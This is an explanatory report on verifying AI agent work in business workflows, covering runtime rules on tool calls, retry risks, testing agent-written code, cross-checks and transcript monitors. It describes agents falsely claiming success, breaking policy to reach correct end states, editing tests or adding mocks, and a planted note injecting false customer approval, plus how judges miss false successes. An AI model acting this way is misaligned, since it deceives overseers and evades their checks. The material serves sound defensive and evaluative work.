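*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a real invoice workflow with the same gap. A program converts a scanned invoice to text, and Anthropic's Claude extracts the fields. Code then repairs the format, converts the numbers and looks for duplicates, and a person reviews ambiguous cases. These steps catch malformed and duplicate output, but they don't fully check the extracted values against the original invoice.

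*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition. It reports that the system rejected 29.4% of tool calls on a benchmark of realistic multi-tool tasks, mostly for reasons other than format. Of all calls, 5.1% failed on format, 8.4% contained invented values, and 4.1% lacked information that an earlier step should have supplied. The other 11.8% failed after the call, most often because the result was empty.

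With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on those tasks was 57.0%. It fell to 52.5% without the preconditions and 46.2% without the postconditions. The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected calls were correct. Its conclusion also describes a benchmark for when models should refuse tools, which doesn't match the system in the rest of the paper, so some caution about the figures is warranted.

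### Enforcing rules outside the model

A company can write "ask before paying a new supplier" in the agent's prompt, but the model may not follow it. Runtime enforcement puts the rule in a separate program between the model and its tools. When the model requests a payment, the program intercepts the request, looks up the facts that the rule needs and evaluates the rule. It can run other rules on the result after the call. If a rule fails, the program has four main options:

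- Block the call and return the reason to the agent.
- Let the agent retry with a corrected request.
- Hold the call until a person decides.
- Allow the call and log the violation.

Blocking suits rules without exceptions, such as never paying the same invoice twice. Asking a person suits rules that legitimate work sometimes breaks. Logging is useful for a new rule, because the company can count the false alarms before letting the rule stop any work.

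*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user.

In one study, researchers wrote 25 rules for 750 risky coding requests. The agent refused many requests but tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 that passed, 58 belonged to two categories in which the code did not contain the requested fault. Excluding those 58 programs, the rules flagged about 91%. Of the 333 flagged programs, 58 turned out to be harmless, which gives a precision of 83%. Every request in the test was meant to be risky, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary work.

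The facts a rule uses must not come from the agent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes a retail agent that reads a planted note claiming the customer has already approved a charge. The paper's program ignores such claims and accepts only a confirmation from a trusted screen, valid once and only for that exact request. If a fact is missing or malformed, the program blocks the call. Otherwise, a rule such as "the order is not cancelled" might pass just because the program couldn't read the order's status.

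### Turning written policy into rules

Most companies already have written policies, and a language model can help translate them into code. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant whose policy is to close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The executable version reads the window positions, compares each with 20 and lists the required actions. With positions of 25, 100, 0 and 10, it requires the agent to close the first two windows. A rule can therefore catch a required action that the agent didn't take, as well as a forbidden one that it did.

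Models often make mistakes when translating written policies into rules. In AgentSpec's tests, a model turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop a household robot from watering plants. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the airline and retail policies of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. One rule required authentication before any action, so it also blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate the customer. Another required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read data.

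Yu and colleagues' system tests each candidate rule against the list of tools and their inputs, without using a model. After these tests and other filtering, 10 of 79 candidate rules remained for the airline and 5 of 53 for retail. The tests can't find well-formed rules that are too strict, so the system also replays old transcripts and counts how often each rule would have blocked a call in a successful run. During development, the replays exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of such calls.

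Two other projects add checks that a company could copy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a model describe each rule in plain language without seeing the original policy, then compares the description with the policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compiles 16 rules for six airline tools and runs them on 33 hand-written test cases. The rules give the correct result in 32.

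The table compares the measured effects of three systems. "Changes" are tool calls that alter data.

| System and test | Rules | Effect on violations | Effect on correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 12 | Completed hazardous tasks fell to zero | Completed safe tasks fell from 59% to 54% |
| LEANGUARD, customer service | 45 | Forbidden changes fell from at least 33 to 0 | Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% if the agent learned why a call was blocked |
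| NOMOS, airline | 10 | Share of changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% | Success over repeated trials rose |
| NOMOS, retail | 5 | Share of changes that broke policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9% | Task success held up |

LEANGUARD has zero violations by design, because the same rules define violations and block them. A language-model judge that compared the tool calls with the full written policy still flagged 5.6% of the guarded conversations, down from 9.7%. The NOMOS results depend on whether the policy lets a customer approve several changes at once. If it does, the airline agent's violation rate without rules is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The agent also made only 116 changes with the rules in place, compared with 353 without them.

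Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. AgentSpec's checks take 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that last 10 to 25 seconds on average, and NOMOS's take microseconds. Using a language model to check the same kind of calls lengthened runs by 74%.

The larger problem is that assertions can block legitimate work. In a banking test of NOMOS, one rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. An invoice agent under this rule could not pay any new supplier, so the program should ask a person instead of blocking the payment.

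### Right result, forbidden route

Rules on tool calls can catch some of the corrupt successes described earlier, in which the agent reaches the correct end state by breaking a rule. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in tau-bench. GPT-5 then judged each transcript, given the policy and the expected result. A success counted as clean only if the agent followed the policy, stated it correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

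| Model | Retail success, reported | Retail success, clean | Airline success, reported | Airline success, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The 27–78% estimate comes from the gaps between reported and clean success. The judge's false alarms change it only modestly. In the least favorable check, about one in ten of the judge's verdicts was wrong, and if one flagged run in ten were actually clean, the range would be about 24–70%.

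Missed violations are a bigger unknown, because these checks covered only what the judge had flagged. Advani found that judges reading transcripts are poor at spotting false successes. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rate the false one more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Spotting a rule violation is a different task, but similar misses would make Cao and colleagues' figure too low. The comparison between models is even less reliable, because GPT-5 had the lowest rate of corrupt success and was also the judge.

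The definition of a violation matters more than the judge's mistakes. In the airline cases that Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand, only 24–35% of the violations were forbidden actions, depending on the model. Most of the others were false statements to the customer. The judge in the LEANGUARD study counted only forbidden tool calls and flagged 9.7% of unguarded conversations, although the models and tasks also differed. The 27–78% range is therefore reasonable evidence that end-state checks miss many violations, but not an estimate of how many a rule on tool calls would stop.

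### What builders check in practice

Few published workflows check a model's output closely. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public workflows on n8n, a platform where people connect apps and language models in a visual editor. About 30% had any error handling, and only 11% had error handling that the researchers could trace to a model's output.

The most common error-handling settings keep the workflow running. The researchers found 2,608 settings that control what happens after an error, such as continuing anyway, and 1,854 that retry a failed step. Only 111 steps deliberately stopped the workflow with an error. In 27% of the workflows, a model's output could reach an outside service, such as email, without a check, and only 2.8% had a person approve the output first.

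Public workflows are often demonstrations, and companies may add checks before using them. The files also show a workflow's design but not how often its checks work.

### When retries select for wrong answers

Retrying after an output fails an assertion is risky, because the workflow may end up accepting a wrong output that happens to pass. Suppose an agent reads a smudged invoice and gets the subtotal of $1,320 and tax of $130 right, but misreads the total of $1,450 as $1,540. The assertion fails because the subtotal and tax don't add up to the total. On the next attempt, the agent misreads the tax as $220, and the assertion passes even though the total is still wrong.

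Suppose each attempt at such an invoice has a 20% chance of being right, a 70% chance of failing the assertion and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing. If the attempts are independent, the retry limit affects the results as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong with no alarm | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 34% | 17% | 49% |
| 3 | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| No limit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

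If an attempt fails the assertion with probability *a* and is wrong but passes with probability *b*, the chance of a silent error after up to *n* attempts is *b*(1 − *a*ⁿ)/(1 − *a*). Retrying produces more right answers, but it also turns some visible failures into silent errors. These probabilities are hypothetical, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. For example, an agent told that "subtotal and tax don't equal total" can change whichever number makes the sum work.

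A retry limit is the simplest remedy. With one retry, about half of these smudged invoices still reach a person. The limit should apply to the invoice as a whole, so that the agent can't get more attempts by restarting the task.

The harness should also save every failed attempt, including the values and the assertion that failed. Clear invoices mostly pass the first time, so those that pass on the third attempt are more likely to be hard to read, and a person can review them first. The record also shows which values changed between attempts. If the tax went from $130 to $220 while the total stayed the same, the reviewer knows to check the tax on the invoice.

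The third remedy is a second check that the agent doesn't see, such as a comparison with the supplier's monthly statement. If this check catches 80% of the wrong amounts that pass after three attempts, silent errors on these invoices fall from 22% to about 4%. An invoice that fails this check should go to a person, because if the harness sent the failure back to the agent, the agent could retry until it passed that check too.

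## Testing agent-written code and data by running it

An agent can write a program to read invoices instead of reading each one itself. A bug in that program affects every similar invoice, but the company can look for bugs before using the program. An executable test, like the ones in Bun's suite, runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result.

A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result for the input tested. The code may still fail on other inputs, and the expected result may itself be wrong.

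### An invoice parser that passes its tests

Suppose an agent writes a JavaScript parser that turns the amount on an invoice into a number. The parser removes the dollar sign and the comma, then converts what is left. It passes three example tests, which each pair one input with one expected output, for the amounts $620.00, $1,450.00 and $2,300.00.

The command for removing commas removes only the first one, so "$1,250,000.00" becomes "1250,000.00". The conversion then stops at the remaining comma, and the parser returns 1,250. No error appears because 1,250 is a valid amount.

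A property-based test states a rule and tries it on many random inputs. For the parser, the rule could be that writing any amount as text and then parsing it must return the same amount. About 90 of 100 random amounts up to $10 million would fail this test, but none would fail if the amounts only went up to $999,999. Whoever writes the test has to choose a wide enough range, but doesn't have to think of the specific input that fails.

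Real test suites have similar gaps. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which code had to send a database password to another program that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches (proposed code changes) by AI agents left out the step that converts other values to text. All of them passed the original test, which tried only a text password, but failed a new test with passwords that weren't text.

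A regression test compares the code's output with that of an earlier version, so nobody has to work out each expected result by hand. *Hallucination to Consensus* (2025) points out that such tests assume the existing code is correct, so they can mask bugs. If a parser misreads $1,250,000 as 1,250, a regression test generated from it could record 1,250 as the right answer and then fail when someone fixes the bug.

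The company can also compare the code with a reference implementation, a separate program that does the same job. If the code replaces an old invoice system, the company can run both on last year's invoices and examine every difference in their output. This gives thousands of comparisons, but it misses errors that both programs make and errors on kinds of invoice that didn't arrive last year.

| Kind of test | Where the expected result comes from | What it misses |
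|---|---|---|
| Example | A person works it out for one input | Inputs that nobody listed |
| Property-based | A rule for all inputs | Errors that obey the rule, and inputs outside the random range |
| Regression | An earlier version of the code | Errors already in that version |
| Reference comparison | Another program | Errors in both programs |

These methods work on data too. If an agent converts five years of supplier records to a new format, a program can convert them back and compare the result with the originals. A difference means the agent lost or altered something. The comparison won't reveal an account number that was already wrong in the old records.

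### Measuring how strong the tests are

A common measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches (the paths the code can take at a decision) that the tests run. Low coverage is a useful warning. *SCATE* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI reported that its tests were "generated and verified" when they covered only 31% of the branches. High coverage is less informative, because a test can run a line without checking what the line did.

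Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool puts a small fault in the code, runs the tests, then repeats this with a different fault. Each faulty version is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Three mutants of the invoice parser show how this works.

| Deliberate fault | Do the three example tests catch it? |
|---|---|
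| Keep the dollar sign | Yes, the conversion fails |
| Keep the comma | Yes, $1,450.00 becomes 1 |
| Drop the cents | No, every example is a whole number of dollars |

The tests catch two of the three mutants, and the surviving one shows what to add. A fourth example, such as $88.95, raises the score to 100%. But the parser still misreads $1,250,000, and the tests miss this because none of the three faults involves a second comma. The score measures only how many deliberate faults the tests catch, and real faults may differ. Mutation testing also can't alter code that doesn't exist, so it won't reveal that the agent forgot to handle credit notes.

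Even good test suites rarely catch 100% of mutants, partly because some mutants behave exactly like the original code. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), a model given the surviving mutants wrote tests that scored about 89% on two sets of small programs.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that mutants (here, plausible but wrong patches written by a model) are a better guide to missing tests than line coverage. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In 190 tasks, at least one previously accepted patch failed the first batch of new tests. Adding tests for lines that the first batch had missed raised this to 198 tasks. Adding tests aimed at mutants that had passed the existing tests raised it to 251.

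The same idea can measure the checks on a whole workflow, as a later section explains.

### Meta's tests for incoming changes

Most tests pass when a programmer adds them, and they guard against later mistakes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests meant to fail right away if a new code change contains a bug. Meta's system runs overnight on changes that look risky.

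1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and lists ways the change could go wrong.
2. It makes mutants of the old version, each with one of those faults.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant.
4. The system runs the tests on the new version. A failure means that the change altered the program's behavior, perhaps by mistake.

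A simpler method treats the change itself as the mutant and looks for any test that passes before the change and fails after it. The table compares both methods with tests that a model wrote without seeing the change.

| How the model wrote the tests | Tests | Passed before the change, failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the change | 4,499 | 2.0% |
| Without seeing the change, aimed at mutants | 754 | 0.8% |
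| Treating the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% |
| From the change's purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4% |

Most of these failures came from intended changes or faulty tests. Language-model judges and hand-written rules screened the failures, and the judges reduced how much people had to review by about 70%. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about the most suspicious failures. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures in production.

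The alarm precision was therefore about 20%, which would be poor for many checks. But false alarms were quick to dismiss, because the team sent engineers a short description of the change in behavior and asked whether they had expected it, rather than asking them to debug a test. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, all 33 would have taken less than three hours.

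That figure does not include the screening. Two engineers, and later four, examined 600 failures by hand to develop the rules. The detection rate is also unknown, because there was no answer key.

### When tests reject correct work

SWE-bench gives an agent a project's code and a bug report, then grades its patch with tests that the agent can't see. The tests come from the developers' fix, so they can require details that aren't in the bug report. Engineers screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for this problem, but many flaws remained.

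OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called get_annotation. The bug report didn't include that name, so a patch failed if it solved the problem with a differently named function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a math function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

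OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are flawed. Epoch AI's estimate was lower, at 5–10%.

OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise this figure.

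A company's own tests can have the same faults. If a test requires the invoice parser to have a certain function name, the instructions should include that name. Otherwise, the test should check only the amount the parser returns. A person should also look at the test when it fails, because an agent told to make every test pass may change correct code to satisfy an incorrect test.

### When tests accept wrong work

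SWE-bench Verified's tests also accept some incorrect patches. Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

When Yu and colleagues inspected the stronger tests, they found and corrected some in 53 of the 500 tasks that were too closely tied to the official fix. Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%. Between one in seven and one in five accepted patches was probably wrong.

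In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but not the unusual ones. All of these were silent errors.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives another reason that wrong patches pass. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature that other tests cover. A company can avoid this by running its whole test suite.

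Human reviewers reject even more of the patches that pass tests, though for more varied reasons. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them the source. Maintainers decide which changes join a project's code. These maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

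Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but others were rejected only because they were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, so METR's figure measures how many patches were ready to use, not how many were wrong. The agents also couldn't respond to the reviewers, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agents also sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the task.

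### Who writes the tests and who can change them

The tests should come from the specification, and someone other than the agent should write them. Someone in the accounts department may know that suppliers print credit note amounts in parentheses, as in "($45.00)," which an agent might not guess from three ordinary invoices. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests take work to produce, because a trustworthy specification can require user effort or extra model calls.

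If a model writes the tests, it shouldn't see the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests detected 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the model had generated them from the faulty code. The model tends to record what the code does instead of what it should do. To avoid this, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave a model the test inputs and the task description, but not the code, and asked it for the expected results.

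*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried a similar approach on ten real bugs in a Java library. Five models described the expected behavior from a plain-language requirement, and their descriptions matched the requirement more closely than they matched the program's behavior. Ten bugs are too few to estimate how often this works.

The company should withhold some tests from the agent. For the parser, it could share the three examples and hold back the property-based test until the end. If the parser passes the examples but fails the property-based test, the agent has probably fitted the code to the examples. As with the hidden check on smudged invoices, the results should go to a person, not the agent.

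The agent needs to run the shared tests but not edit them, so the harness can make those files read-only. The final run should use a fresh copy of the tests and their settings from outside the agent's workspace, since a settings file can make the test program skip tests.

When a changed requirement means a test has to change, the agent can propose the change, and the completion report should list it separately from the changes to the code. A line such as "expected amount for invoice 2088 changed from $1,450 to $1,540" is easy to overlook among hundreds of lines of new code but stands out in a separate list.

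The report should list new mocks as well. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake bank that accepts every payment. Mocks make tests fast and safe, but a test with that fake bank passes even if the real bank would reject the payment. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to modify tests and to add mocks.

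### Tests written before or after the code

An agent that tests its own finished code can easily copy a mistake into the test. It might run a parser on $1,250,000, see 1,250 and use that as the expected result. If the agent writes the tests first, it has no output to copy, but it can still misunderstand the task and make the same mistake in the tests and the code.

The benefit also depends on not changing the tests afterwards. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests first, then revises both the tests and the code as it runs them. These revisions can fix a bad test, but they can also change a correct test to match faulty code. Saving the original tests lets a reviewer see which happened.

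Tests written from the requirements can improve agent-written code. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang and Wan (2026) had coding agents build 20 web applications. Their system wrote acceptance tests from the requirements, ran them in a browser and told the agent what had failed. This raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points with capable models. A weaker model benefited only when a stronger one did the testing.

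Tests that agents write for themselves while working seem to matter much less. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran four models on SWE-bench Verified with instructions either to write new test files or not to, and compared the results with runs under the standard instructions.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, standard | Tasks solved, new | Change in input tokens |
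|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant, although a drop of about six percentage points for Kimi is still consistent with the data. The models didn't always follow the instruction, which would make any effect look smaller.

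The contents of the test files may explain the weak effect. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five that checked one. Printing a wrong value doesn't trigger an error, so the agent has to notice the mistake itself.

Chen and colleagues measured whether the tests helped agents solve tasks, but not whether the tests revealed errors to anyone else. They also didn't compare writing tests before the code with writing them after it. The case for writing tests first therefore rests mainly on evidence that models copy faulty behavior when they can see it.

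Imperfect tests can be useful while the agent is working. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system whose generated tests were often wrong but still helped it fix more bugs. The agent can treat such a test as a hint, but a test used to decide whether to accept the work has to be right.

### What testing costs

Example tests take almost no time to run, and a property-based test with 100 inputs takes 100 short runs. Mutation testing is slower because it repeats the suite for each mutant, so 200 mutants and a 30-second suite take 100 minutes. A company can run mutation testing overnight, as Meta does with its catching tests, or limit it to the lines the agent changed.

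Having a model write stronger tests is cheap compared with an engineer's time. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 per task to strengthen the tests for 251 tasks, or about $1,250 in total. But their method needs a correct solution to start from, which a company usually doesn't have for new work.

Checking the tests themselves takes more work. For the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. A company can't practically do this for every test, but one person can confirm the expected results of the tests that code must pass before it goes into use.

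## Cross-checking with an independent source or a second model

A test needs an expected result, which usually doesn't exist for a single fact such as the amount on one invoice. The company can instead get a second answer from another source and raise an alarm if the two differ. This cross-check misses any error that both sources share.

### Five kinds of second source

The table lists second sources roughly from least to most independent. In each case, the agent has misread a $1,450 invoice amount as $1,540.

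| Second source | Example | Errors it can share with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | The agent reads the scan a second time | Misread digits, misunderstood instructions, habits from training |
| Another model | A different company's model reads the scan | Misread digits, misunderstood instructions |
| A different method | A program adds up the items on the invoice | Faults in the scan |
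| A different data source | The company's own purchase order | A wrong price in the original order |
| The counterparty's own records | The supplier's monthly statement | The supplier's billing mistakes |

The counterparty, the other side of a transaction, keeps records that the agent can't affect, but they aren't independent of the invoice. If a supplier delivers 10 boxes and bills for 12, its invoice and its statement both show 12, and only the company's delivery record reveals the overcharge. The best source therefore depends on which error the company wants to catch.

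### What shared errors do to a cross-check

Suppose an agent and a checker each read 1,000 invoices and misread 10%. If their errors are independent, the checker also misreads 10% of the 100 invoices the agent misreads, so both are wrong on 10 invoices, or 1% of the total. If the checker shares 60% of the agent's errors, both are wrong on 60 invoices, or 6%. In the table, we assume that they give the same answer when both are wrong, so the check doesn't flag the error.

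| | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that raise an alarm | 90 | 40 |
| Agent's errors that raise no alarm | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms (only the checker is wrong) | 90 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| Alarm precision | 50% | 50% |

The company can't tell from its alarms that detection has dropped. It sees 80 disagreements instead of 180, with the same precision, and might well conclude that the agent has improved. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right unless the company knows how often they make the same mistakes.

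In the invoice example, a checker that shares 60% of the agent's errors would catch about four of the nine wrong amounts, while comparing the amounts with the suppliers' statements could catch all nine.

Comparing two answers is also less likely to expose an error they share when few answers are possible. Two wrong readings of a long account number will often differ, which still shows that something is wrong, but two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the error goes unnoticed.

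### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, several such versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defense system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

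Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. By Knight and Leveson's formula, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Shared faults also appeared across the two universities. Proponents of N-version programming disputed the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

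*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Rewriting the unclear passage might fix an ambiguous specification, which adding another agent doesn't do.

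Majority voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. In a million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when a pair both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages cover only questions that both models missed, so they don't measure how many of one model's errors the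 other shares.

Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Pairing two of the best models may therefore provide a less independent check than one would expect, even if different companies made them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement in a newer test of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models didn't have or on a court ruling from after their training. A company can cause the same problem by giving two models the same incomplete file.

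Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

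### Asking a model whether the agent succeeded

A common cross-check is to have a language-model judge read the agent's transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested such judges on false successes, using 9,876 tau2-bench runs by agents built on eight models.

False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, or about one run in ten. In the telecom tasks, they made up only 3% of failures, or 15 cases in 4,050 runs. The simulated telecom customer could also check the state of the system, so a false claim was harder to sustain. This is consistent with the idea that a second observer helps, but telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and its tasks may differ in other ways.

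Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each. Some prompts gave the judge a checklist or left out the agent's closing message. Advani measured performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

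The highest score for any judge was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the closing message. The same model scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Advani's statistical classifier, which counts words and two-word phrases in the closing message, scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

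The judges seemed to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. When Advani paired false successes with honest failures, the judges rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed in 70–82% of pairs, so a judge like this is best at finding failures that the agent has already reported.

When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison understates the judge's relative performance. Advani's figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test data but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs.

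Comparing the two at similar false-alarm rates removes this problem. The table makes this comparison using rates calculated from Advani's results, with precision adjusted to the 7% mix.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 10% flagged | 5% | 72% | 50% |
| Best judge, 10% flagged | 8% | 13% | 11% |
| Classifier, 20% flagged | 15% | 89% | 31% |
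| Best judge, 20% flagged | 16% | 25% | 10% |

The judge still does much worse. But all five judge models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Limits of the text classifier

Advani's labels depend on the phrases in each failed run's closing message. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 that excluded ambiguous runs. The larger concern is that the classifier reads the same message used to assign the label. Every false success in the data contains a completion phrase, but a real success doesn't have to, so the classifier may partly be detecting the labeling rule. Removing the 30 most predictive terms barely changed its score, but that test allowed the same tasks in both the training and test data, which makes high scores easier to get.

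The AppWorld part of the study avoids this overlap, because the labels come from a status field and the classifier is given only the list of tool calls. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. But the task was to tell false successes from runs in which the agent had reported failure, which a company can do by reading the status field. The task didn't test whether the classifier could tell false successes from genuine ones. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

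The classifier doesn't transfer well to new domains. It scored about 0.69 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 labeled examples of each class from the new domain raised the score to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. To collect 100 false successes, a company first needs another way to find them, such as reading back the result of each action.

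### When run length explains the score

A monitor can score well without detecting anything that matters. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared monitors with rules that ignore a run's content. On 660 customer-service runs, counting the steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, because failed runs tended to be longer. A model judge scored 0.43, which is no better than guessing, and called 99% of the runs failures. The judge was one mid-sized model with one prompt, and about 90% of the runs had actually failed.

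Transcript length is also an unreliable signal. It scored 0.74 on airline tasks but 0.46 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. A monitor that has learned to associate long runs with failure could therefore get worse when used on different work. Advani compared the text classifier with judges and a larger neural network but not with transcript length, so it is unclear how much of the classifier's score length alone would match.

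Some monitors try to identify the step at which a run went wrong. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, always choosing the last step was correct 67–96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the labeling convention placed the error at the point where they did so. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failed runs, and in only 11% of them could they confirm a step that made the goal unreachable. A designer considering such a monitor should first check whether it is more accurate than always choosing the last step.

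Their best single monitor reached 0.79 by measuring how far the model's internal activity was from its activity in successful runs. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't have when they use a model over the internet. The monitor would also raise many false alarms. If it flagged 10% of successful runs by mistake, only 25% of its alerts would be real failures when 5% of runs failed, and only 6% when 1% did.

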